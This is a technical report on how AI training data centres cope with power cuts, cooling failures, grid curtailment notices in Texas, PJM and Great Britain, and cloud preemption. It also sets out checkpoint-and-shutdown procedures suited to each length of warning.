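Backup for a training hall is expensive because the load is so large. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site, which probably trains models for OpenAI, has 636 megawatts of computing equipment. Running it on batteries for five minutes would take 53 megawatt-hours of storage. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the GPUs there have no UPS, on-site generators or second power feed. Microsoft instead chose a location with a dependable grid supply. It says the site can achieve 99.99% availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, at the cost of a site with 99.9%.

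Going without backup can save more than the lost computing time is worth. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $24.1 billion and has the capacity of 769,000 H100s, an older NVIDIA GPU. If backup added 1% to the cost, it would come to $241 million. Even at $5 per H100 per hour, that would pay for about 63 hours of complete downtime. A training run can repeat lost work, but a business that serves customers around the clock can't accept outages as easily.

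A training run can resume after a sudden shutdown only if it has a checkpoint. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) summarises a discussion among data-centre managers from ten organisations. One risk they listed was that if a whole site fails, "the model can be lost and will need to start over". That should happen only if the run has no durable copy or its only copy was destroyed with the site.

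Downtime that averages 53 minutes a year can also come as one very long outage. Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026) describes a February 2026 power failure in the company's West US cloud region that began with an on-site transformer. The listed duration is 43 hours and 48 minutes, about as much downtime as 99.99% availability allows in 50 years.

### Why cooling can fail first

GPUs with backup batteries often have no backup power for their cooling. Davis and Bizo report that most data centres protect computers with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) but leave out the cooling system to save money. After a power cut, the servers keep producing heat while the pumps and chillers are stopped.

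In air-cooled halls this was usually acceptable. Uptime Institute's presentation *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023) described cooling failures as tolerable for "minutes rather than seconds". But the densest AI racks use liquid, which pumps push through metal cold plates mounted on the chips. Davis and Bizo estimate that losing pump power affects ordinary cold-plate systems within seconds. They estimate that systems whose coolant boils at the chip last about 30 to 60 seconds, and that servers submerged in a tank of coolant last for minutes. Davis reports in *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* (2026) that large operators mostly favour cold plates with a water-based coolant, which are among the systems affected soonest.

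A simple formula shows why there is so little time:

$$t = \frac{m\,c\,\Delta T}{P}$$

Here $m$ is the mass of water that absorbs the heat, $c$ its heat capacity (4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree), $\Delta T$ the temperature rise the equipment can tolerate, and $P$ the heat output. Microsoft's racks draw about 140 kilowatts each. If the chillers stopped but the pumps kept running, 100 litres of water serving one rack would warm by 10 °C in 30 seconds. If the pumps stopped too, the small amount of water already inside the cold plates would have to absorb most of the heat.

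Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia made the clearest measurements in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (2017). They switched off both coolant pumps on a rack of servers and timed how long the processors took to start throttling, or slowing down to limit their temperature. The times below are for the most powerful processors, rated at 160 watts.

| Processor load | Coolant at 45 °C | Coolant at 20 °C |
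|---|---|---|
| Full | 23 seconds | 34 seconds |
| One quarter | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Idle | 305 seconds | 353 seconds |

Processors throttle before they shut down, so a save may still be possible for a short time after these limits are reached. The researchers restarted the pumps before the heat could damage the processors, so their times don't show when a protective shutdown would occur.

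Current hardware would probably overheat sooner. Microsoft's 72-GPU racks use nearly 2 kilowatts per GPU, counting its share of the other components, which is about twelve times the rated power of the processors in the test. Vertiv, which sells backup power for pumps, claims that a high-power chip can reach its thermal limit in under a second, but cites no test. A cautious plan for a cold-plate rack at full load would allow only a few seconds.

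The table's idle row may matter most for a stop procedure. With warm coolant, idle processors took 13 times as long as fully loaded ones to reach the limit. So when cooling fails, the control software should stop the training calculations immediately and then save.

Cooling can also fail without a power cut. According to a technical brief from Vertiv, a voltage dip of 10% to 15% can stop pumps and fans even though the servers can keep running through short disturbances, and temperatures can then rise by 10 °C in under 30 seconds. A mechanical fault in one pump is usually less serious. Davis reports that large sites commonly install one or two more coolant units than they need, and Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) notes that spare equipment takes over in most failures. However, a power cut can stop every unit at once, including the spares.

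Backing up the pumps takes much less capacity than backing up the GPUs. Vertiv specifies a UPS of 90 to 120 kilovolt-amperes (roughly the same in kilowatts) for the coolant units that serve a 4-megawatt block. That is 3% or less of the computing load. But those pumps only move heat from the racks to the building's water system, which keeps warming until the chillers restart.

A tank of chilled water can cover that delay. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026), by an engineer at the consultancy Cundall, models a total loss of grid power. In one case where the cooling equipment had no UPS power and there was no storage tank, temperatures passed the industry's limits within seconds. UPS power helped, but a tank made the biggest difference. The model matched tank temperatures measured in a live power-loss test in October 2025 to within 0.2 °C, which supports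 its results for the tanks more than its predictions for the chips. A column published by ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, also mentions larger cooling loops as a way to absorb heat. By the formula above, absorbing one megawatt of heat for five minutes takes about 7 cubic metres of water if the water warms by 10 °C. The Atlanta site would need roughly 4,500 cubic metres, nearly two Olympic swimming pools.

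Cooling doesn't always return when power does. Wild describes chillers in Sydney that restarted, received water that was too hot, and shut down again after a few minutes. Cooling can also take many hours to restore. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the status updates that Amazon Web Services (AWS) posted during an overheating incident, starting at 17:25 Pacific time on 7 May. Within half an hour, AWS reported rising temperatures in one data centre and a loss of power to some hardware. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* gives a cooling failure as the cause. According to SingleStore's *AWS Outage May 2026* (2026), a database company's account, cooling was back to normal at 13:50 the next day, more than 20 hours after the first update. The outage also affected storage volumes, so a training run whose only checkpoint was on one of them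 would have had to wait too.

### Fitting one save into the battery time

These cases lead to a two-part design rule. A recent durable checkpoint must exist before the shock, because batteries can fail or someone may deliberately disconnect them. Where a site has backup power, it should last long enough for at least one more save:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{copy}} + k\,t_{\text{save}} \leq t_{\text{battery}}$$

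Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time to detect the failure and stop training, $t_{\text{copy}}$ is the time to copy the state off the GPUs, $t_{\text{save}}$ is the write time from the previous section, and $k$ is the number of attempts the plan allows for. The batteries have to power the servers, the network switches, the storage system and the coolant pumps.

This example uses the 24 TB checkpoint from the previous section and assumes that the batteries can carry the hall at full load for five minutes. Detection takes 10 seconds and copying another 10, which leaves 280 seconds for writing if the GPUs keep running at full power. If the control software instead idles the GPUs right after detection, and this halves the hall's power draw, the remaining charge lasts twice as long and leaves 570 seconds for writing.

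| Sustained write speed | Time to write 24 TB | GPUs at full power | GPUs idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GB per second | 2 minutes | Time for two attempts | Time for four attempts |
| 50 GB per second | 8 minutes | Fails | Time for one attempt |
| 20 GB per second | 20 minutes | Fails | Fails, with under half the data written |

Idling the GPUs reduces the minimum write speed needed for a single attempt from 86 to 42 GB per second. The control software has to idle them automatically, since a person would probably need most of the available time to understand the alarm. If the pumps have no backup, even 10 seconds may be too long to wait before stopping the GPUs.

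*Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) models a larger version of this idea, in which site batteries power a training load until its next checkpoint allows a shutdown. The simulation uses 15-minute steps and a single temperature for the whole hall, so it can't represent the seconds after a pump failure. It also fixes checkpoint times in advance, whereas an operator on battery power can start a save immediately.

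None of this helps a data hall like Microsoft's in Atlanta if its GPUs lose power and have no backup batteries. The run then falls back to its last complete checkpoint. If it saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes and each takes 2 minutes to reach durable storage, it loses at most 12 minutes of work.

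## The notice that grid operators and cloud providers give

Grid shortages often build over hours, as hot weather raises demand or power stations stay out for maintenance, so the grid operator can warn large customers before cutting their supply. Cloud providers can also warn their customers, because they decide when to take machines back. Promised notice ranges from 30 seconds to 24 hours, and some of the grid rules are still proposals.

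The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of Texas. PJM Interconnection runs the largest US grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Both rely on curtailment, in which a large customer reduces its power use when instructed, and on load shedding, in which utilities disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout.

| Arrangement | Notice | Who triggers it | Status |
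|---|---|---|---|
| Texas: data centre sharing a connection with an existing power station | 30 minutes to stop drawing power; one order adds a warning 60 minutes ahead "when practicable" | ERCOT | Binding on at least three approved projects |
| Texas: new large site with backup generators | "Reasonable notice", with no number | ERCOT, through the utility | Law in force; detailed rule unfinished in May 2026 |
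| Texas: paid service for sites of 75 MW or more | 24 hours | ERCOT | Law in force; detailed rule unfinished in May 2026 |
| Texas: new large site during load shedding | No minimum | ERCOT and the utility | Law in force; work on protocols not begun in May 2026 |
| PJM: interim service for new sites of 50 MW or more | Utility completes the cut within 10 minutes | PJM, through utilities | Rejected on 9 October 2026 |
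| PJM: three new transmission services | 5 minutes | PJM | Proposed, with a requested start of 16 March 2027 |
| PJM: federal emergency order on backup generators | None reported | US Department of Energy authorises, PJM instructs | Latest order ran from 13 to 16 October 2026 |
| Great Britain: forced cuts in demand | Warning when cuts are likely within 30 minutes | National Energy System Operator | In force |
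| Amazon Web Services: discounted spare machines | 2 minutes | Provider | In force |
| Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure: discounted spare machines | About 30 seconds | Provider | In force |

### Thirty minutes in Texas, and sometimes longer

A co-located data centre takes electricity directly from a neighbouring power station, before it reaches the public grid. Texas lawmakers worried that such deals would take existing supply away from everyone else. Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, therefore requires a review when a customer of 75 megawatts or more wants to connect this way to a power station that was on the grid before September 2025. ERCOT studies the effect, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas approves the deal, refuses it or attaches conditions.

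ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) sets out three messages that its control room sends to these sites:

1. A **preparedness notice** asks the data centre and the power station to be ready. Nobody has to reduce anything yet.
2. An **action notice** instructs the data centre to cut its consumption or switch to backup generators, and the power station to send its output to the grid. Both must comply within 30 minutes.
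3. A **resume notice** tells them that they can return to normal.

The commission attached the 30-minute condition to a 265 MW data centre beside a wind farm in April 2026, and to a 760 MW data centre beside a gas plant in May. In late July it approved a second, 260 MW data centre at the same wind farm. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, that order keeps the 30-minute limit but tells ERCOT to give at least 60 minutes of advance notice "when practicable". Utility Dive reports that the site can volunteer for a 10-minute response, and that the cut can extend to opening its circuit breakers if necessary.

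The two periods are consistent if the hour applies to the preparedness notice and the half-hour to the action notice. The site would then have up to 90 minutes between the first message and the deadline if ERCOT sends the warning a full hour before the instruction, or 60 minutes if the hour runs to the deadline. Neither account of the order makes clear which is correct. But the hour's notice is conditional, and the data centre has a 30-minute limit once instructed, so a planner can count on only 30 minutes.

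Thirty minutes is generous notice for a training run. The hypothetical stop described earlier took 14 minutes including its margin, 3 of them for saving. With the same allowances for everything else, a 30-minute notice leaves 19 minutes for the save, enough to write a 24 TB checkpoint at about 21 GB per second. If the run's operator has faster storage, there is time to repeat a failed save. The preparedness notice is also useful because the run can save a checkpoint then and continue training. If no emergency follows, the operator has lost only the time for one save.

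The 30 minutes start when the customer receives the instruction, and the customer may not be the company training the model. In *Texas Senate Bill 6*, a talk on the new law, Van Winkle (2025), an attorney at the Texas commission, noted that the state has to deal with owners of data centres as well as their tenants, and that some processes still go through utilities or other intermediaries. Crusoe, for example, is developing the second data centre at the wind farm in partnership with Google, but the electricity customer is a separate company called Ensign. If Google trained a model there, the instruction would have to go from ERCOT to Ensign and then to Google's engineers. A tenant whose lease sets no deadline for passing on the instruction could lose much of the 30 minutes.

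### What Texas has not yet settled

Senate Bill 6 also covers new data centres that are not next to a power station, but it gives them less certainty about notice.

ERCOT gives the longest notice, 24 hours, through a paid service. It has to buy commitments from customers of 75 MW or more to reduce demand in an anticipated emergency. A day is long enough for almost any training run to save, power down and even move to another site if the operator has spare capacity there. But ERCOT can't give a day's notice of many emergencies, because it may see a winter storm coming that far ahead but not the sudden failure of a large generator. According to Van Winkle's summary, the service excludes customers who already cut back when power becomes expensive and those who sell another reliability service. The commission separately bars co-located data centres from paid demand-reduction programmes, so sites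 under the 30-minute rule can't join the 24-hour service.

New sites must also disclose backup generators that can carry at least half of their demand. After ERCOT has used up nearly all the reserves it can buy, it may direct these sites, on "reasonable notice", to run their generators or cut their demand. Because the phrase gives no length of time, a planner cannot compare it with a run's stop time. ERCOT must still decide at what point in an emergency it can send such a notice.

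The law sets no minimum notice during load shedding. Utilities must have the equipment to curtail large sites that connect after 31 December 2025, and must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible". The utility might phone first and allow an orderly shutdown, or it might cut the site's power from its control room. A careful site operator would plan for the second case, in which the site has only as much time as its batteries provide.

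ERCOT's *89th Legislative Session* (2026), a progress table from May 2026, shows that the commission had finished its rule for co-located sites in March. ERCOT expected the rule on connection standards, which includes backup generators, in August, and the rule for the 24-hour service in October. It had not started on the load-shedding protocols because the commission had not yet decided whether they needed a separate rule. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect, and ERCOT postponed the next phase of its connection studies. White & Case notes that the audit collects information and does not itself change any obligation, so the notice periods have not changed.

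### PJM's ten minutes, and why regulators rejected the plan

PJM expects to run short of power stations. Its latest capacity auction, in which it buys promises of future supply, fell 6.8 gigawatts below what it needs to keep the risk of blackouts to one event in ten years, according to T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments*. Its response was a scheme called Interim Resource Adequacy Service, under which new sites of 50 MW or more could connect without bringing new generation if they reduced their load or switched to backup power when supply ran short.

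PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* gives the sequence in detail. PJM would first issue an alert and a warning, whose timing it left to a later operating manual. In a shortage, it would then send each utility that owns transmission lines a number of megawatts to remove, and the utility would "initiate and complete the reduction within 10 minutes". The order of cuts also mattered:

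- Electricity buyers with non-firm transmission service, which PJM may interrupt, would lose it before anyone else.
- New large sites without their own supply would follow. Among them, PJM could cut sites with no arrangement for new generation before sites whose promised power station was not yet running.
- Customers whom PJM pays to reduce demand would come next, in the programme called pre-emergency load management.
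- Forced disconnection of ordinary customers would remain the last step.

The deadline is short because PJM wanted to protect its primary reserves, which are the power stations and other resources that can respond within about ten minutes, and to keep major transmission lines within safe limits. A cut that took half an hour would come too late to replace those reserves.

If the utility has ten minutes, the data centre has less, because the utility first has to work out which sites to cut and contact them. Even the full ten minutes would be too short for the hypothetical stop, which takes 11 minutes without the save, including 4 for a human decision. If software made the decision immediately, the operator would have 3 minutes to save, and a 24 TB checkpoint would need storage that writes 133 GB per second. Saving early, when PJM issues its alert and warning, would help a great deal, but only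 if those notices reached the people running the training.

PJM filed the plan with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in August. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while the states regulate retail sales. FERC rejected the plan on 9 October 2026, and T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* quotes its reasons. Most large sites are retail customers, and FERC found that the plan appeared to place obligations directly on them, dictate which of them would lose power, set a retail rate through its payments for curtailment, and discriminate against large loads. None of these objections concerns the 10 minutes.

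FERC did approve the registry of large sites that went with the plan. Utilities now report the location, timetable and power supply of each site of 50 MW or more. PJM can submit a revised curtailment plan, but according to Kearney's Reuters report, *Une commission américaine approuve le registre des centres de données*, PJM would have to explain why data centres should lose power before other large users.

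### Five minutes by contract

PJM filed a different plan on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, it offers three new kinds of transmission service and a faster study process for new connections. One is an interim service, and the other two let a customer contract for a fixed amount of firm or interruptible power. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains that a site connects sooner if it agrees to cut its power use under certain conditions. The site must show that it can do so within five minutes of an instruction. The first failure to comply would bring a 120-day suspension, and the second would end the service.

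This plan looks more likely to survive than the last one because it concerns transmission service, which FERC regulates, customers choose it, and FERC had asked for something like it. The National Law Review reports that in December 2025 FERC found PJM's existing rules unjust and unreasonable and told it to create new transmission options, including an interim non-firm one. PJM has asked for a decision within 120 days and a start date of 16 March 2027. A separate PJM filing on ride-through covers whether large computing sites stay connected during a disturbance.

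For a run on 100,000 GPUs with no other power supply, at $5 per GPU-hour, a 120-day suspension would idle $1.44 billion worth of computing capacity, while losing 33 minutes of unsaved work would cost about $275,000. The operator should therefore cut the power within the five minutes, even if the checkpoint is only half-written. Frequent routine checkpoints matter more under a five-minute rule like this because the final save may not finish.

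Other US grid operators are moving towards interruptible service by different routes. In June 2026, FERC ordered PJM and five of them to justify or change their rules for large customers. Holland & Knight describes a proposal from the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States. Customers on one of its new services would have to cut their power use to zero whenever the local price rose above $25 per megawatt-hour, far below the triggers that operators in New York, New England and the Midwest propose. A training run on that service might have to stop often, and the burden of restarting would then matter more than the length of any single warning. The run's operator could watch the price approach the limit, but a price forecast is a weaker basis for a stop than a message with a deadline.

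### Federal orders to run backup generators

The US Energy Secretary can order power stations to run in an emergency, and in 2026 the Department of Energy used emergency orders to extend this to backup generators at data centres. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* describes an order from May that let the grid operator PJM call on large customers with backup generation as a last resort before rolling blackouts. PJM expected less than 5,800 MW of reserves during the hot spell at the time, with Maryland and Virginia under the most strain. The article says that data centres were curtailed but gives no site, time or amount, and the order shows only that PJM had permission.

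The October order came with more visible warning. On Monday 12 October, PJM issued a maximum generation alert because unusually warm weather coincided with planned maintenance. The federal order took effect the next day and lasted until 16 October. The order allowed PJM to direct backup generators to run before declaring the highest level of grid emergency, at which supply can no longer meet demand. T&D World notes that PJM's alert required no action from customers. A training operator in the region could still have treated the alert as a day's notice that an instruction might follow, and saved checkpoints more often until the week was over.

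The Department of Energy estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. Sites with generators could in principle keep training through such an order, but they would have to move their load from the grid to the generators, and backup equipment can fail when it is needed, as it did at Nebius and Brookhaven. Saving a checkpoint just before the transfer takes little effort and would limit the work lost in a failure. A training hall like Microsoft's in Atlanta, whose GPUs have no on-site generators, could comply only by stopping.

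### A British warning that sets a maximum

Great Britain's Grid Code, the technical rulebook for the electricity network, provides for a warning called Demand Control Imminent, which the National Energy System Operator issues when it expects to order cuts in demand within the next 30 minutes. The order may come after 25 minutes or after 2, so 30 minutes is roughly the longest warning a customer should expect. In Texas, by contrast, a co-located data centre has the full 30 minutes to comply.

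A British data centre can get a longer warning by offering to cut its demand through the capacity market, which pays participants to be available to supply power or reduce demand when the system is short. The system operator sends a Capacity Market Notice four hours before an expected shortage, and providers face penalties only if they had at least four hours' notice. As in Texas, customers without a contract may get minutes of warning instead of hours.

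### When a cloud provider takes the machines back

Cloud companies sell spare machines at a discount on condition that they can reclaim them when other customers need the capacity. Amazon Web Services calls these Spot instances and normally gives two minutes' warning before it reclaims one. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure give about 30 seconds for their equivalents. Software on the machine has to check for these warnings, and providers do not guarantee that every one will arrive in time.

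The customer doesn't have to lower the site's power, so it can use the whole notice period to save a checkpoint. If detecting the warning takes 10 seconds and copying the state out of the GPUs takes another 10, as assumed earlier, two minutes' notice leaves 100 seconds to write the checkpoint. Writing 24 TB in that time would require 240 GB per second. Thirty seconds' notice leaves only 10 seconds to write, which would require 2.4 TB per second, more than the 2 TB per second that Meta reported for the storage used for Llama 3.

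Those figures assume that the provider takes back the whole cluster at once. If it reclaims only one of the 625 servers in a 5,000-GPU run, that server has to save only about 38 GB of the state, which it can write in 10 seconds at a realistic 3.8 GB per second. The other servers must save their state from the same training step for the checkpoint to be usable, but they have more time to do it. Interruptible machines therefore suit small runs and runs that can continue with fewer servers.

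Capacity with a fixed end date suits a long run much better. Amazon sells GPUs in reservations called Capacity Blocks, and the customer knows the end time at purchase, which gives days or weeks of warning. Amazon begins to shut down ordinary instances 30 minutes before the stated end, so a final checkpoint scheduled for the stated end would come too late.

### Who should lose power first, and with how much warning

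Grid operators argue that the newest and largest customers should lose power first if they have not brought their own supply. PJM's board wrote that such sites should not make the grid less reliable for everyone else. PJM's independent market monitor went further and filed a complaint with FERC, asking for PJM to have the authority to refuse large customers it could not serve reliably. FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026 because, RTO Insider reports, the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any rule without that authority. FERC added that the monitor had raised very important issues.

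The Texas dispute over the second data centre was about how far this argument extends. Together, the two sites can draw about 525 MW, but the wind farm produces at most 265.5 MW. Crusoe and its partners argued that cutting power to both would be double-counting, because the law was meant only to make up for the generator that co-location takes off the grid. ERCOT replied that developers could otherwise attach huge data centres to very small generators and leave most of the demand exempt from cuts. The commission sided with ERCOT because, if only the first data centre stopped, the second would absorb the wind farm's output and none of it would reach the grid.

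That reasoning justifies a cut to the second site, but the companies had a fair complaint that the rule removes far more demand than the wind farm could supply. A narrower rule might have let the second site draw power from the grid while the wind farm sent its output to the grid. But the two flows would pass through the same connection and cancel out, and in an emergency ERCOT cares about the net flow.

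Crusoe also argued that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and lose data. The commission answered that the grid's needs come first, and that developers accept this risk in return for a faster connection. For training, the data-loss argument is weak, since half an hour is ample time to write a checkpoint on reasonable storage. Hardware damage is a more plausible concern. Lablup's cluster had trouble restarting even without a site-wide shutdown, and some servers in a large cluster may well fail when thousands are switched off and on. However, the hardware risk depends more on how often and how gently a site shuts down than on whether it has 30 minutes or 60.

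The two regions also differ on payment. PJM's rejected plan would have credited curtailed sites at half the rate it applies in the most severe emergencies, and charged the cost to the customers who benefited. Texas pays co-located sites nothing and bars them from paid programmes. Ensign argued that this would deprive ERCOT of demand it could control in a shortage, but the commission rejected the argument. Utility Dive also quotes Chris Talley, a co-founder of GridTracker, who thinks co-location in Texas now essentially requires full backup capacity, though he called this an "untested assumption". That may be true for a site that serves users around the clock, but a site that only trains models could use a tested stop procedure instead, for much less money.

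Regulators have mostly argued about who decides. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, wants state regulators to set clear rules for the order of cuts. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, he thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but only after voluntary reductions have run out. This would be hard to apply, because a utility can't tell from a meter whether a building is training a model or running a hospital's records system, and many data centres do several things at once. PJM's registry plan included a description of each site and details of its backup generators, but no specific entry for the kind of computing inside.

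The same information would help to answer FERC's question about discrimination. A training run can stop, wait a day and continue from its checkpoint, whereas a cloud service fails its users as soon as it loses power. A sudden stop also physically damages some factories. These are good reasons to cut training before most other large loads, including other data centres, but they don't justify treating every large data centre alike, as both the Texas rule and the PJM plan largely do.

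Companies that resist being cut early may also be hurting their chances of getting longer notice. Early in a shortage, a grid operator still has reserves and can wait half an hour for a customer to finish, but it can't wait once utilities are disconnecting neighbourhoods. An early place in the queue does not guarantee a long warning, since PJM's plan would have put data centres near the front and still given their utilities only ten minutes. But a training operator who can stop cleanly in 15 minutes could offer to be cut first every time in exchange for a fixed 30 minutes' notice, starting when the message reaches the people running the model.

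## Choosing a stop procedure that fits the window

An operator may have much less time to stop a run than the notice promised, because messages can arrive late and storage can run slowly. The operator therefore needs several procedures, from one that takes seconds and saves nothing to one that takes a day, and a rule for switching from a longer procedure to a shorter one. In all but the shortest windows, the servers receive a signal, agree on a last training step, save the state, check the files and only then shut down.

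### How the stop signal reaches a training job

Most large clusters run a scheduler, which assigns machines to jobs and takes them back. Slurm is a widely used one. CoreWeave's *handle slurm signals*, a guide from a GPU cloud company updated in October 2026, describes what happens when someone cancels a Slurm job:

1. Slurm sends the job's processes a signal called SIGTERM, which asks them to shut down.
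2. It waits for a fixed time, which is 30 seconds by default on CoreWeave's service.
3. It sends SIGKILL, which ends every process at once. No program can catch or delay this signal.

Most training scripts ignore SIGTERM, so the job runs until SIGKILL and loses everything since its last checkpoint. The default time between the two signals is 30 seconds in Google's managed container service, according to Google Cloud's *Understand how to do host maintenance on GKE*, and in the GPU scheduler covered by NVIDIA Run:ai's *Best Practices*. Run:ai allows up to 5 minutes, and Google gives an example with 10. If an engineer receives a 30-minute notice from the grid operator and simply cancels the job, the job may get only 30 seconds before SIGKILL.

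To use the notice period, the training program needs a handler, a short piece of code that runs when a signal arrives. The usual handler only sets a flag, which the training loop checks after each step. The handler shouldn't end the program itself, according to *SLURM preemption*, part of the documentation for a training framework from Harvard's Kempner Institute. If one process quits during an exchange between GPUs, the others may keep waiting for it, and leftover shared memory or network ports can block the next job.

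CoreWeave and the Kempner Institute give conflicting advice about how to send the stop signal to the training program. The Kempner script has Slurm send SIGTERM to the job's launch script 120 seconds before the end, and relies on Slurm's `srun` command to pass it to the training program. CoreWeave warns that `srun` converts SIGTERM into SIGKILL. If so, the Kempner script would kill the training program instead of prompting it to save. CoreWeave recommends having Slurm signal the training program directly, or passing on SIGUSR1, which `srun` leaves unchanged. An operator can check how a given cluster behaves by cancelling a small test job.

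SIGUSR1 is also the better choice for a planned manual stop. The Kempner Institute recommends sending it with Slurm's cancel command, which triggers a checkpoint save without starting the 30-second countdown. The operator can then wait for the save to finish and send SIGTERM only if the deadline is close.

### Agreeing on a last step, saving and checking

A stop signal can reach one server slightly before the rest. If that server stops to save after step 500 while the others begin step 501, the others wait for gradients that never arrive, and the save stalls too. JAX, Google's machine-learning library, avoids this by having every server save one step after the highest step any server has reached. If the highest is 500, every server trains through step 501 and then saves. The *signal handler* in NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel training software uses a simpler check in which all the GPUs share whether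 any of them has received the signal.

Under JAX's rule, a run has to finish its current step and possibly one more. With Meta's 20-second steps, that can take up to 40 seconds, so a job with the default 30 seconds of notice might be killed before it starts to save.

Each server then writes its own share of the state. Some software can also merge the shares into a single model file that other tools can read. Resuming the run doesn't require this extra work, and NVIDIA provides a setting that postpones the merge.

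Before the servers shut down, the software should confirm that every expected file has reached durable storage with the correct size and checksum, then publish the checkpoint by marking it complete. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, which changes if the contents do. According to NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, an unfinished save keeps a marker and is never published, and the next save of the same step replaces it. These checks catch missing or damaged files, but they don't prove that the run will load and continue. Proving that requires a trial restore, which takes far longer.

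Many frameworks write checkpoints in the background, so a program can exit before its last save is complete. The *Preemption Tolerance* guide for Orbax, a checkpointing library for JAX, gives the example of a run that normally saves every four steps and receives a preemption signal at step 6. Orbax saves at step 6, and the program has to wait for the write to finish before it exits.

Exiting promptly after the save also matters. Google Cloud's *Preserve training progress using Autocheckpoint* covers Google's own AI chips, whose maintenance begins when the program exits or after 5 minutes, whichever comes first. A program that saves but doesn't exit keeps training until the 5 minutes are up, then loses the work done after the save. During a power emergency, it would also keep drawing power for no benefit.

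### A procedure for each window

An operator should choose the longest procedure that fits and keep checking that it still does. While a save is running, the test is

$$t_{\text{left}} > \frac{S_{\text{left}}}{B} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{power}}$$

Here $t_{\text{left}}$ is the time to the deadline, $S_{\text{left}}$ the amount of data not yet written, $B$ the write speed measured during this save, $t_{\text{check}}$ the time to check the files, and $t_{\text{power}}$ the time to shut down the remaining equipment. If the test fails, the software should automatically switch to the next shorter procedure. The table's rules are suggestions, and if a window falls between two rows, the shorter procedure applies.

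| Window | What the run saves | What it abandons | Who approves | When to drop to a shorter procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | Nothing new | All work since the last complete checkpoint | Nobody | There is none |
| 30 seconds to 2 minutes | One checkpoint, if it fits | Unfinished reinforcement-learning attempts, the merged model file | The run's owner, in advance | The save would end too late |
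| 10 minutes | One checkpoint and the attempts that can pause quickly | Other unfinished attempts | The run's owner, in advance; the engineer on call has one minute to cancel | The save would end too late |
| 30 to 60 minutes | A checkpoint at once and another just before the stop | Attempts that cannot pause | The engineer on call, for the stop but not for the saves | No decision 12 minutes before the deadline |
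| A day | The same, plus a tested copy at another site | Little or nothing | The head of the training run and the site manager | An order to cut power arrives, or less than an hour remains |

**Under 10 seconds.** The software has time to protect the equipment but not the latest work.

1. Stop the training calculations at once, because GPUs without coolant can overheat within seconds.
2. Start no new save, but let any write already under way continue while the storage has power.
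3. After the shock, restart from the newest checkpoint marked complete.

This procedure depends entirely on routine saves. *FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) tested a method that saves only when a warning arrives. On eight GPUs, an emergency save took about 0.9 seconds, but the researchers timed each simulated crash to leave enough time for it. The paper notes that the method gives no protection against a crash without warning. A run that relies on it alone has nothing to restart from after a sudden power cut.

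Cloud providers usually give **30 seconds to 2 minutes** of notice before taking back discounted machines, which leaves no time for a human decision.

1. Receive the signal and compare the expected save time with the time left.
2. Drop unfinished reinforcement-learning attempts and any optional work, such as evaluations.
3. Agree on the last step and write the full state to storage outside the machines. NVIDIA Run:ai warns against local disks because the job may resume on a different server.
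4. Check the files, publish the checkpoint and exit.

If a training step takes longer than a few seconds, the software can save the state from before that step instead of finishing it. Frameworks that check for the stop signal only between steps don't do this, so runs that use them should keep their steps short. Saving a 24 TB checkpoint within two minutes would require writing more than 200 GB per second, because the rest of the stop procedure takes time too. Most runs of that size would therefore use the under-10-second procedure and rely on their routine checkpoints.

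**10 minutes.** The human decision has to happen in advance, because the engineer on call took 4 minutes to decide in the earlier example.

1. Authenticate the order automatically and alert the engineer, who has one minute to cancel.
2. If a routine save is already running and there isn't time for a new one as well, let the running save finish and start nothing else.
3. Stop handing out new reinforcement-learning attempts.
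4. Agree on the last step and copy the state into the servers' main memory. The GPUs can then begin to power down while the servers write the copy to storage.
5. Check and publish the checkpoint, then shut down the servers, followed by the storage.

**30 to 60 minutes.** The operator can save first and decide afterwards.

1. Start a save immediately and keep training.
2. Confirm the warning through a second channel, such as a phone call to the grid operator's control room.
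3. Let short reinforcement-learning attempts finish and pause the longer ones.
4. If the engineer approves the stop, take a second checkpoint early enough to allow another try if it fails.
5. Check it, then lower the power gradually.

A run with a 24 TB state and storage that writes 20 GB per second needs 20 minutes for one save, so a second save won't fit into a half-hour window. Any training after the first save begins would be lost, so the operator may as well stop the GPUs then.

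**A day.** The operator has time to test the checkpoint instead of trusting it.

1. Agree on a stop time. Some training software accepts one directly, and AMD's *Fault tolerance and elastic training* lists a setting that ends a run after a fixed number of minutes.
2. Copy a recent checkpoint, the code and the data to another site. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, 24 TB takes about 5 hours and 20 minutes.
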